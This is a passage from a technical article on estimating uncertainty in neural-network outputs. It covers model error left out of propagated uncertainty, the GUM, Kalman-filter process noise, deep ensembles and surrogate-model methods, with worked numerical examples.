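A more general formula holds for noise of any size. Let m(z) = g(z) − f(z) be the model error at the true input, and let B be the difference between the output g(x) and the average of f(z) over the true inputs that could have produced the reading. With t² now standing for the average variance of the target noise over those inputs,

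average squared error = Var g(z) + Var m(z) − 2 Cov(g(z), m(z)) + B² + t².

Propagation by sampling estimates only Var g(z). It understates the error when twice the covariance between g(z) and m(z) is less than Var m(z) + B² + t², and overstates it when twice the covariance is greater. The covariance is positive if the network responds too strongly to changes in the input, so that its high outputs are too high and its low outputs too low. It is negative if the network responds too weakly.

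This also shows why one can't get the total variance by just adding the propagated variance and a variance for model error at the true input. In the original example, Var g(z) is 0.09 and Var m(z) is 0.01, which add up to 0.10. The covariance is −0.03, so its term adds 0.06, giving the correct total of 0.16. With the steeper network, the two variances add up to 0.40 and the covariance term subtracts 0.24, which again gives 0.16.

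### Several inputs and outputs

With several inputs and outputs, the slopes become Jacobians. Write F for the Jacobian of the true relationship, J for that of the network, S for the covariance matrix of the input noise, T for that of the target noise, and b for the vector of model errors. The average of the error vector times its own transpose is then approximately

F S Fᵀ + b bᵀ + T,

and the linear rule gives J S Jᵀ. The comparison can come out differently for different outputs of the same network, so error bars that are too wide for one may be too narrow for another.

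Slope errors matter most when the effects of several inputs nearly cancel. In the battery example of the previous section, the network's slopes of 0.3 and −0.1 points per millivolt turned a shared 4-millivolt sensor offset into a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the second slope were really −0.2, the correct standard deviation would be 0.4 points, so an error of 0.1 in one slope would have doubled the result.

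The off-diagonal entries of b bᵀ matter when someone combines outputs. If model error makes two outputs each 0.4 too high, their sum is 0.8 too high, which gives a squared error of 0.64. Treating the two model errors as independent would give 0.32. The model errors would cancel in the difference between the two outputs.

### When the assumption is harmless

If the network's slope is about right, the size of the understatement depends only on r, the ratio of √(b² + t²) to the propagated standard deviation. The actual root-mean-square error is √(1 + r²) times the propagated standard deviation. When r is one third, the actual error is 5% larger, which few users would notice. It is 12% larger when r is one half and 41% larger when r is 1. Assuming a perfect model is therefore safe when r is small, as it is with a poor sensor, an accurate network and little target noise.

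In *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the charge of a lithium-ion cell from 300 successive values of voltage, current and temperature. For one set of readings, it estimated a charge of 85.8%, with an uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points from the inputs and 0.3 from the network. They question whether 0.3 is negligible, and give a combined uncertainty of 1.5 (the rounded parts give 1.43). Here r is about 0.2, and leaving out the network's uncertainty understates the total by only a few percent, which a driver could ignore. The network's share is larger in their other case, which estimates a power plant's output.

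It is hard to know whether b really is small. The battery network's overall root-mean-square error was 2.69%, nine times the 0.3-point uncertainty that Angrisani and colleagues assigned to the network at that reading. If an error of 2.69 points applied there, combining it with the 1.4 points from the inputs would give about 3.0, double their total. That is probably too pessimistic, since the 2.69% may already include some input noise and covers readings where the network does worse. But whether the perfect-model assumption is harmless depends on whether the error there is closer to 0.3 or 2.69 points, and finding out requires testing the network on cases with known answers, not just propagating uncertainty through it.

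Such cases are easiest to get when a network imitates a slow computer simulation. Anyone with the simulation can run it at new inputs and measure b directly, and the targets may have no noise. But b is then only the error relative to the simulation, which may itself be wrong about the world.

### The same assumption in measurement science

Engineers who carry input noise through a network often cite the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). Its 2008 edition is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The GUM's basic method is to propagate input uncertainties through a formula, and a trained network seems able to take the formula's place.

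JCGM states that the method assumes one can model the measurement as accurately as the result requires. This assumption is rarely in doubt for a formula such as the volume of a cylinder, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from the length and diameter. A network's accuracy depends on its training, so someone has to check whether the network is accurate enough.

Angrisani and colleagues base their version of the requirement on a different passage. They cite the GUM's companion vocabulary, the VIM, for the rule that "definitional uncertainty" should be negligible, and they apply this rule to trained networks. Definitional uncertainty comes from the limited detail in the definition of a quantity (OIML, *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, 2012). For example, a steel bar expands as it warms, so its length to the nearest micrometre depends on its temperature. If the definition doesn't specify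 a temperature, many lengths are equally correct.

Model error is a different problem, because a network can estimate the charge 1.5 points too low however carefully someone has defined it. Angrisani and colleagues themselves note that the choice of model doesn't affect the definition of the quantity, and that an error term represents the difference between the trained network and the true relationship. They are still right that using the GUM's method on a network without checking the network's error may understate the uncertainty, but JCGM's condition about the accuracy of the model supports that conclusion more directly than the rule about definitions does.

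The GUM calls for including model uncertainty, as Thompson noted, and provides a way to do so. If data show that the model isn't accurate enough, JCGM requires users to revise it or add input quantities. One can therefore treat the model error as an extra input and write the quantity of interest as g(z) minus the model error. The slope with respect to this input is −1, so its variance contributes unchanged to the variance of the quantity of interest.

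This turns b into a correction. Suppose tests show that the network in the worked example reads 0.4 too high at such inputs, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. Subtracting 0.4 from the output reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.57 to √(0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.42, because the much smaller variance of the estimate of b replaces b² in the original formula. Nobody can correct an error they haven't noticed, and JCGM accepts that an unrecognized systematic effect adds to the error of a result without appearing in its stated uncertainty.

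Part 6 of the GUM, OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), covers building and checking models and includes a weighing example that shows the effect of an omitted term. Laboratories compare two masses by the forces they exert on a balance, and usually assume that gravity is equally strong for both. But a steel kilogram is larger than a platinum-iridium one, so its centre of gravity is higher and gravity there is very slightly weaker. Ignoring this causes an error of about 3 micrograms, which is far too small to matter in most weighings but about as large as the standard uncertainty in the most accurate ones.

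Part 6 acknowledges that most models are only approximations good enough for their purpose. When someone uses a simple model because a better one is too difficult, OIML recommends estimating the resulting uncertainty as far as possible and adding a term for it. Its recommended checks include measuring reference materials with known values and comparing results from alternative models, which should agree to within their stated uncertainties. Two separately trained networks whose outputs differ by 2 points, each with a propagated uncertainty of 0.2, would fail that comparison. Passing it would be weaker evidence, since both networks could have the same error.

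Some of this advice suits simple formulas better than networks. OIML considers testing the extremes and a few points between them usually sufficient to check a model over its whole range. That is reasonable for a calibration curve with three or four coefficients, but a network with five inputs has 32 combinations of extreme values, and its output can bend in many places between them. OIML also describes using purely empirical functions outside the range of their data as particularly dangerous, and this warning applies fully to networks.

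### Model discrepancy in statistics

Statisticians gave model error its own term well before the current interest in neural networks. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan considered how to use real observations to adjust the unknown constants in a computer simulation and then make predictions with it. Even with the best possible constants, the simulation will differ from reality, so they included a function for the difference. With g standing for the simulation, their equation is

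y = ρ g(z) + D(z) + ε,

where ρ is an adjustable scaling constant and D is the model discrepancy. If ρ is 1, D(z) is the model error with its sign reversed. They also listed uncontrolled inputs and the variation that remains when the inputs are fixed as separate sources of uncertainty, which roughly match input noise and target noise.

The discrepancy D is unknown, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. In this distribution, the values of D are strongly correlated at nearby inputs and almost independent at distant ones. An observation therefore greatly reduces the uncertainty about D at nearby inputs but has little effect on it far away.

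Suppose that, before any observations, D has a standard deviation of 0.4 everywhere, and that the correlation between its values at two inputs a distance d apart is e^(−d²/2). If someone measures D exactly at one input, the standard deviation of D falls to about 0.19 at a distance of 0.5 from that input but is still almost 0.40 at a distance of 2. Propagated uncertainty instead depends on the input noise and the shape of the network, and can be just as small far from the training data as in the middle of it.

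If one adjusts the simulation's constants and the discrepancy term D together, the observations mainly constrain their combined effect, so quite different constants can fit equally well with different discrepancies. A trained network avoids that problem because its weights are already fixed, which leaves D as the only unknown function. But the 0.4 and the distance over which the correlation fades are assumptions until there are enough observations to estimate them, and those observations must come from the conditions in which people will use the network.

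## Can model error be added layer by layer, as in a Kalman filter?

Kennedy and O'Hagan added one discrepancy term to the output of a whole model. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects, adds a similar term at every step. It alternates between predicting a changing quantity and correcting the prediction with a measurement. A neural network also works in steps, one per layer, so one could try adding model error at each layer.

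### The prediction step

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of a system's state, such as the position and speed of a train, and a covariance matrix S for the errors in that estimate. A model of motion predicts the next state, and the covariance becomes

predicted covariance = J S Jᵀ + Q,

where J is the Jacobian of the model of motion. The first term is the linear rule. The second, Q, is the covariance of the process noise, which stands for what the model of motion gets wrong during the step. Other versions of the filter change only how they compute the first term. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025) treats them all as one procedure with interchangeable propagation methods.

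Suppose the train's position has a standard deviation of 3 metres and its speed 0.5 metres per second, with independent errors. If the model assumes constant speed, after 10 seconds the first term gives the position a variance of 3² + (10 × 0.5)² = 34, or a standard deviation of 5.8 metres. But the driver may have braked or accelerated, which the model leaves out. If this typically shifts the train by 4 metres in that time, Q adds 16 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 7.1 metres.

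Kalman filters for spacecraft need a Q for the same reason. *Adaptive and Dynamically Constrained Process Noise Estimation for Orbit Determination* (2019) lists forces that no model captures perfectly, including atmospheric drag and the pressure of sunlight. According to the US Navy report *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), Q reflects the designer's confidence in the model, with smaller values meaning more confidence. Setting Q to zero therefore assumes that the model is perfect.

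In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) build Q from a description of how the model fails. In one of their error models, small random forces disturb the spacecraft's velocity. Over short steps, this adds variance to the velocity in proportion to the step length, and to the position in proportion to the cube of the step length. They warn that entries of Q picked by hand become invalid when the step length changes.

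### Why a small Q makes a filter overconfident

Sabatini (2026) explains in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* that averaging repeated readings of a constant is the same as running a Kalman filter with Q set to zero. If a thermometer's readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C, then after 1,000 readings the filter gives the average a standard deviation of 0.03 °C and the next reading a weight of about one thousandth. But if the temperature has been rising by 0.01 °C per reading, the average is 5 °C too low.

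Without Q, the filter leaves the drift out of its stated uncertainty and gives new readings too little weight to correct the error. With a Q of 0.01, the weight of each new reading settles at about 10%. The typical error is then about 0.24 °C, and the filter's stated standard deviation is 0.31 °C.

A filter can also be overconfident when its estimates are as good as possible. Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error*, simulated a slowly varying quantity and estimated it from noisy measurements. They then made both Q and the measurement variance ten times too small. The estimates didn't change, because the weights depend only on the ratio of the two variances, but the coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 36%. (That was one simulated run. In theory, the long-run figure is about 46%.)

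An incorrect model of motion can make a filter's stated error too small or too large. In *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021), a filter with the wrong linear model underestimated its error, and one tracking a chaotic system overestimated it.

### Treating layers as time steps

Titensky and colleagues applied the prediction step to a trained network in 2018. They treated each layer as a time step and the values of its units as the state. No measurements arrive between the input and the output, so they didn't need the correction step. At layer k the covariance is

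Sₖ = Jₖ Sₖ₋₁ Jₖᵀ + Qₖ,

where S₀ describes the input noise and Jₖ is the layer's Jacobian, which they write as F. For a layer of ReLUs, Jₖ is the weight matrix with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Writing out two layers shows what the method does:

S₂ = J₂J₁ S₀ J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ + J₂ Q₁ J₂ᵀ + Q₂.

The first term is the linear rule for the whole network. Each of the other terms is one layer's Q propagated through the layers that follow it, and none depends on the input noise.

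Their main test used a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each. They trained it on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and it reached 92.8% accuracy. They then assigned independent noise to each of the 784 pixels in a picture of a 9. The noise had a variance of 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

With every Q set to zero, the error bars closely matched the spread of the outputs from 5,000 Monte Carlo samples. With Q included, the input noise hardly affected the error bars, which differed by at most about 0.01 across six noise levels. Titensky and colleagues attribute this to the small entries in each layer's Jacobian, which mean that repeatedly multiplying by the Jacobians and adding the Qs brings the covariances towards the same values.

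### What their Q measures

To estimate Q, Titensky and colleagues ran a further 10,000 images through the network. For units i and j of a layer, they computed

Q(i, j) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum over images n of (hₙ(i) − h̄(i)) (hₙ(j) − h̄(j)),

where hₙ(i) is the value of unit i for image n, h̄(i) is its average over all the images, and N is 10,000.

They describe Q as the error from the network's weights and biases, but the formula measures how much the layer's values differ from one image to another. It can't measure error because it contains no correct answers. This objection is an inference from the formula, not a finding they report.

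A perfect digit classifier shows the problem. Its output for "9" is 1 for every image of a 9 and 0 for every other image. If a tenth of the images are 9s, this output has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.3 even though the network never makes a mistake.

More generally, the output g is the true relationship f plus the model error m, so for a single output

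Var(g) = Var(f) + Var(m) + 2 Cov(f, m),

where the variances and the covariance are taken across images. If m is zero everywhere, Var(f) remains. If m is 0.4 for every image, the result is still Var(f), because a constant error adds no variation.

The formula can also give zero when the error is large, as it did for some digits in the network with 56.1% accuracy. Given the same picture of a 9, that network produced a non-zero output only for the digit 4.

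Adding this Q at every layer also counts the same variation more than once. Suppose each layer of a six-layer network copies a single number exactly, and this number has variance v across images. Each layer's Q is then v, so the method adds 6v to the output variance even though the network makes no errors.

This explains why the error bars overlap. Two handwritten digits usually differ from each other by much more than noise of 0.05 per pixel changes either one, so a Q that measures differences between images can easily be much larger than the input noise. The overlap doesn't show that the network's own errors matter more than the input noise.

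Titensky and colleagues also compared the error bars, with input noise set to zero, against the network's root-mean-square error on labelled images of the same digit. They expected the root-mean-square error to be smaller, reasoning that it covers only the final layer while the error bars accumulate error through all the layers. But an early-layer error that affects the output is already part of the output's error, so if Q measured model error, the two figures should roughly agree on average. Overly large error bars would be expected if Q instead measures the differences between images. Titensky and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is also rough because no single image is typical of its digit.

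The Monte Carlo test therefore supports the paper's method of carrying input noise through the network, but the paper's results don't support the claim that adding Q makes the total uncertainty more accurate.

### What a valid Q would need

A valid Q needs errors measured against a reference. Kalman filters have one because measurements keep arriving. The difference between a measurement and its prediction is called the innovation. If the measurement is of the state itself and the errors are independent with mean zero, then

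variance of the innovation = J S Jᵀ + Q + R,

where R is the variance of the measurement noise. In the train example, suppose a satellite receiver measures the position with a variance of 25, and its readings differ from the predictions with a variance of 75. Since J S Jᵀ is 34, Q must be 75 − 34 − 25 = 16.

This calculation requires R. When both Q and R are unknown, the current innovation isn't enough to separate them, so some of the methods that Tandeo and colleagues review also use the correlation between innovations at successive times. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) adds a check that the innovations are pure random noise, as they should be if the filter is tuned properly. *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) trained a network to adjust Q and R at each time step using the filter's own statistics. The network can scale each variance to between 0.1 and 50 times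 its starting value.

Hidden layers have no such reference. Titensky and colleagues note that nobody knows what a hidden layer should output. There is no single right answer, because doubling the weights and offset going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it doubles the unit's value without changing the network's output. One exception is a compressed copy of a larger network with matching layers. The original then provides correct values for every layer, but only for measuring the error that the compression introduced.

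Even if one could assign an error to each layer, adding the variances would mean treating the errors as independent. Training adjusts all the layers together, so a later layer can learn to compensate for a flaw in an earlier one. The errors would then partly cancel, and adding their variances would overstate the total.

Labelled data supply the correct outputs, so model error can be measured directly at the output layer, but at no other. One can therefore put all the model error into the last Q and set the others to zero, though this gives up the layer-by-layer approach.

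### Weight uncertainty at each layer

Later methods avoid the need for correct hidden values by starting from uncertainty in the weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for its weights instead of a single value for each. Wagner, Wu and Huber (2021), in *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning*, compute the variance of each unit's weighted sum as

wᵀSw + hᵀVh + Tr(VS).

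Here w and V are the mean and covariance of the unit's weights, h and S are the mean and covariance of the incoming values, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term propagates the uncertainty in the incoming values. The other two add model error, as Q does in the Kalman filter, and are zero if the weights are known exactly.

Suppose a unit has one weight, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and one incoming value, with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.2. The three variance terms are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0004, so the standard deviation of the product is 0.50, compared with 0.40 if the weight were exact. If the incoming value's mean were 30 instead, the second term would be 9 and the standard deviation about 3. This Q therefore depends on the input, whereas Titensky and colleagues added the same Q for every image.

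Wagner and colleagues also use the labels to adjust the hidden layers. After each training example, they replace the predicted output with the correct answer and work backwards, correcting each layer's values and weights according to how strongly they vary with the layer above. This is a Kalman smoother, which revises earlier estimates using later information. *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri, 2020) had introduced a similar method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. A follow-up, *Analytically Tractable Hidden-States Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), describes how that method carries uncertainty from the inputs and the weights forward together.

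The resulting variances can still be too small. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, Wagner and colleagues found that going through the training data ten times instead of once reduced the root-mean-square error from 8.4 to 5.7. But the negative log-likelihood, a score that heavily penalizes confident errors, rose from 3.7 to 8.4. They attribute such increases to variances that are too low. The variances are probably too low because each pass updates the weights as if the examples were new. Similarly, counting every thermometer reading ten times would make the stated standard deviation of the average temperature about three times too small.

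Many of these methods also simplify the calculation by ignoring covariances between units. *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (2021) does this, while acknowledging that the correlations are generally not zero.

Weight uncertainty also does not include error from misspecification. Suppose we fit a straight line to 10,000 exact points spread evenly along the curve y = x² between −1 and 1. The best line is flat, at a height of about 0.33, so it is 0.67 too low at x = 1. The standard formula for uncertainty in the line's two coefficients gives a standard deviation of only about 0.006 at that point. More data would shrink this standard deviation without reducing the error.

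### Adding noise or scaling the variance

Another approach is to inject random noise into the layers, as dropout does by switching off units at random. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) approximates, without sampling, the variance this noise causes in the output, and finds the approximation more accurate when the noise enters near the output. But the amount of noise depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. The paper leaves it to future work to learn this rate from data.

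*SDE-Net* (Kong, Sun and Zhang, 2020) uses a second network to set the amount of noise. This network is trained to give little noise for the training inputs and a lot for copies of those inputs with random noise added. The spread over repeated runs then indicates how unfamiliar an input is, but it doesn't estimate the size of the error, because the noise network is trained without the main network's errors and the designer sets the maximum noise.

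Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, come closer to using measured errors. Their method carries weight uncertainty through large image and image-and-text networks in two to three times the computation of an ordinary run. It multiplies the variance at several layers by factors that they fit to labelled data held out of training. The labels give the correct values only for the output, but fitting all the factors together lets output errors influence the variances in hidden layers.

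They compared this with a single factor at the output, as in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), and with no factor. The table gives averages over six image and question-answering tests. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

| Scaling of the variance | Calibration error | Share of inputs the network can answer with at most 1% errors |
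|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 | 27.3% |
| One factor at the output | 2.24 | 26.4% |
| Factors at several layers | 2.19 | 28.7% |

Multiplying every input's output variance by a single factor removes nearly all of the calibration error that scaling can remove. Layer-by-layer factors mainly improve the ranking of inputs by certainty, which a single factor can barely change.

Wieczorek and colleagues introduced the factors to correct for approximations in the calculation, such as ignoring covariances, and not to represent model error. Fitting the factors to labels may still capture some model error. But they multiply the existing variance instead of adding to it as Q does, so they cannot make up for the missing error if that variance is zero. If the weight uncertainty is close to zero, as it is for the straight line with 10,000 points, the factor would have to be very large.

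## Does disagreement between networks measure model error?

If five networks trained for the same task give five different answers, at least four of them are wrong, so disagreement is evidence of model error. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because networks that share their data, inputs and training method can make the same mistakes.

### Turning uncertain weights into a variance

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that someone trains on the same data from different random starting weights. If network m of M outputs gₘ(x), and the average output is ḡ(x), then

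ensemble spread = 1/(M − 1) × the sum over networks of (gₘ(x) − ḡ(x))².

Suppose five networks estimate the charge of one battery cell as 58.1%, 58.9%, 58.4%, 59.2% and 57.9%. Their average is 58.5%, with a variance of 0.295 and a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points. If cells in this condition hold 60.0% on average, as in the first section's example, all five estimates are too low, and their average is off by 1.5 points, nearly three times the standard deviation.

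Ensembles take a lot of computation. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, rate them among the best methods available but note that an ensemble usually needs at least five to ten networks and can't be applied to a single network that is already trained.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. After training, the same input is run through the network 10 to 100 times with units switched off at random, and the variance of the outputs is taken. Suppose the last layer adds up 100 terms of 0.6 percentage points each to reach an estimate of 60%. If each term drops out with probability p, and the remaining terms are scaled up to preserve the average, the variance is 100 × 0.6² × p/(1 − p). A dropout rate of 10% gives a standard deviation of 2 points, and a rate of 50% gives 6 points. Training at a different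 rate would also change the weights, but the calculation still wouldn't compare the output with the correct answer.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It treats the weights as Gaussian around their trained values, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The linear rule then carries this uncertainty to the output, as it did for input noise, except that q now holds the slopes of the output with respect to the weights:

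variance = qᵀ H⁻¹ q.

For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Bigi and colleagues therefore treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. If h is the vector of values entering that layer, and K is the sum of hhᵀ over the training examples, the variance is proportional to hᵀK⁻¹h. With squared-error training, the constant is the variance of the noise in the targets.

Suppose the last layer has a single weight, the target noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and h has a root-mean-square value of 1 over 400 training examples. At a new input with h = 3, the variance is 4 × 9/400 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3 points. With 40,000 examples, it would be 0.03 points.

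### What the networks share

Write G(x) for the average output over all the training sets, starting weights and other random choices that could have occurred. The model error of one network is (G − f) + (g − G). Since g − G averages zero, the cross term disappears when we square and average:

average squared model error = (G − f)² + Var(g).

The gap G − f is the bias, the error that remains after averaging over everything that could have varied. Part of the variance comes from random choices with the data held fixed, and the rest comes from how the average result would change with a different training set. A deep ensemble has only one training set, so its spread estimates only the variance from random choices.

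Suppose the bias is −1.2 points, random choices contribute a standard deviation of 0.54 points and the choice of training set contributes 0.7. The root-mean-square model error of one network is √(1.44 + 0.29 + 0.49) = 1.49 points, but the spread of the ensemble is 0.54, because it mainly measures the error from random choices. Most people use the average of the five networks as their estimate. Averaging divides the variance from random choices by five but leaves the other two terms unchanged, so the error falls only to 1.41 points.

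The spread cannot reveal the bias, because adding the same amount to every network's output leaves each difference gₘ − ḡ unchanged. It partly reflects errors that the networks only partly share. If each network's errors have an average square of v, and the average product of two networks' errors is ρv, then the spread averages (1 − ρ)v. When ρ is 0.9, the standard deviation of the networks' outputs is about a third of their root-mean-square error.

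Some causes of bias affect every member of an ensemble. One is noise in the training inputs. In the first section's example, sensor noise made the learned slope 20% too shallow, and retraining from another random start would give the same slope. Another cause is regularization, a general name for methods, such as dropout or stopping training early, that keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its data, partly by making the learned function too smooth.

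### A test with a known answer

*Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025, revised 2026) tests this on a problem where the true function f is known. The input x lies between 0 and 1, f(x) = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the target noise has standard deviation x². Below x = 0.4, there is almost no noise, but the curve goes through more than seven full waves. About 18% of the inputs fall in this difficult region. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the targets are noisy.

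Deep ensembles were trained on 50, 100 and 500 examples. Where the curve was wavy, the networks smoothed over it and made large errors. Their errors were similar, so the epistemic estimate (the ensemble spread) stayed low. The estimate of target noise was far too high in this region, although the data had almost no noise there.

To measure the full variance, the researchers drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks includes the effects of both the random starts and the training data. The ensemble's spread was close to the variance from random starts but missed the variance from the data. The result was similar for a real data set of more than a million observations, which they divided into 100 separate training sets.

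The next table compares several methods trained on 500 examples. Bootstrap ensembles train each network on a random resample of the data to imitate different training sets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws complete sets of weights from an approximation to their Bayesian distribution. The spreads are square roots of the variances reported in the paper, and the bias is the mean deviation from the true curve.

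| Method | Spread (standard deviation) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 200 networks, 20 training sets | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The ensembles and dropout give uncertainties smaller than the full variance and smaller than their own bias. Resampling the data didn't help the bootstrap ensemble much. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo give spreads over five times too large, contrary to the paper's statement that every method falls below the 200-network figure. The Laplace figure also varied enormously between runs. Jiménez and colleagues attribute high Bayesian estimates on small training sets to a failure to learn the function.

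They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That is sensible for ensembles, but their table suggests it isn't safe for every method. Between 100 and 500 examples, the deep ensemble's average spread fell by about a quarter and its average bias by about a third, so the averages don't support the stronger idea that extra data only makes an ensemble more confident. The problem is concentrated in the wavy region, where the fit stayed poor.

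### Why a learned noise output absorbs bias

The inflated noise estimate follows from how such networks learn it. They have a second output, v(x), for the variance of the target noise, and training minimizes the average over examples of

(y − g(x))² / (2v(x)) + ½ ln v(x).

The first term is large when v is too small for the errors, and the second keeps v from growing without limit. Consider one input x, and let the target noise have variance t². The noise averages zero, so the average of (y − g)² is t² + (g − f)². Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

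v = t² + (g − f)².

The output meant to estimate target noise therefore tends towards the target variance plus the squared model error. Jiménez and colleagues give the same result in their appendix, but the version in their main text counts the target noise twice. They also point out that several popular changes to this training method improve g but do not change the formula for v.

In the worked example from the section on the perfect-model assumption, the model error was 0.4 and the target noise 0.1. A learned noise output would tend towards a variance of 0.17, which is a standard deviation of 0.41. This equals the √(b² + t²) that propagation left out, so the total uncertainty can be about right even though it is wrongly labelled as noise. Nearly all of the 0.17 is model error that a better network could remove, but someone told that it is irreducible noise would have no reason to try to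 improve the network.

Adding the ensemble spread to the learned noise counts some of the error twice. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the networks' errors have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their noise outputs average 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.18, which already includes the spread, and adding the spread again gives 0.19. The expected squared error of a large ensemble's average prediction is 0.17. The stated standard deviation is only about 6% too large here, because most of the error is bias.

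This result assumes that errors on the training examples are typical of errors elsewhere. A network that passes through every training point has no errors there, so v shrinks towards zero however wrong the network is between the points. The second output is also a fitted function and may average the errors over a region. If the training inputs were noisy, v also includes the variation this causes, so adding propagated uncertainty to v can count input noise twice.

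### A reply: calibrating the spread

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for whether a spread can be trusted. It applies to binary classifiers that produce several probabilities for each input, one from each member of an ensemble. The classifier is epistemically calibrated if, for every set of probabilities, the share of inputs receiving that set that belong to the positive class equals the set's average.

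An equivalent condition is that the members' average squared distance from the observed share equals their variance. If two members give 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.7 and their variance is 0.01. When 70% of such inputs are positive, the average squared distance is also 0.01. When 90% are positive, the average squared distance is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05, so the variance is too small by a factor of five.

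Hoarau calls this result complementary to that of Jiménez and colleagues, because bias prevents a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty in general, but a user can still trust a model that passes the test. In experiments on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, Monte Carlo dropout and a variant that drops individual connections did fairly well, while random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst.

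But a classifier can pass the test with wrong probabilities, because the test compares its answers with the share of positives in a group and not with the true probability at each input. If half the inputs in the group have a true probability of 0.5 and half have 0.9, the share is 70%, and a classifier whose average is 0.7 passes although it is off by 0.2 on every input. A classifier whose members all answer 0.5 to everything passes on a balanced data set, with a spread of zero. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated classifier, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives. The test can catch some errors that members share, but it does so with labelled data, which the spread alone doesn't use.

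### Imperfect copies of exact simulations

Bias matters most when there is little noise and plenty of data, as is usual for a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow simulation. Swinburne and Perez (2024) show in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* that ordinary Bayesian methods fail in these conditions in the same way as the straight-line formula in the previous section. The variance of the weights shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of examples, but the error from misspecification remains.

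Their remedy starts from the errors at the training points. For each point they find the weights that reproduce it exactly while increasing the overall loss as little as possible, and they call these pointwise optimal parameter sets, or POPS. For a model that is linear in its weights, let u be the features of the point, r the amount by which the best fit misses it, and A the inverse of the average of uuᵀ over the training data. The weights then change by

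(r/ℓ) A u, where ℓ = uᵀAu.

The method samples evenly from a box that encloses all the resulting sets of weights. The justification is that a distribution of weights must include, for each data point, some weights that fit it. Otherwise the distribution gives that point almost no probability, and its average score on noise-free data becomes infinitely bad.

For example, the straight line fitted earlier to y = x² was flat at 0.33, and so 0.67 too low at x = 1. Here u is (1, x), A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 3, and ℓ is 1 + 3x². The point at x = 1 has r = 2/3 and ℓ = 4, so the height at the centre rises by 1/6 and the slope by 1/2. This gives the line 0.5 + 0.5x, which passes through (1, 1). Repeating this for all the points gives a box with central heights from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 1 its lines range from −0.5 to 1.0, which just includes the true value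 of 1.

Elsewhere, the box overstates the error. At x = 0.58, the flat line crosses the curve and so has no error, but the box's lines still range from about −0.29 to 0.79.

Unlike an ensemble, this method uses r, the measured error at each training point, so it can detect a bias. Its main restriction is that it needs far more data than weights, because if a model fits every training point exactly, r = 0 everywhere and the box has zero size.

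Swinburne and Perez tried the method on interatomic potentials, fast functions that estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. The training data come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation that gives nearly the same answer each time. For a tungsten potential with 1,596 weights, between 0.2% and 2% of test values fell outside the range of the sampled models' predictions, with fewer misses for larger training sets. The samples implied an average error 23% larger than the actual one, so the range was not excessively wide.

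### Interatomic potentials in 2025 and 2026

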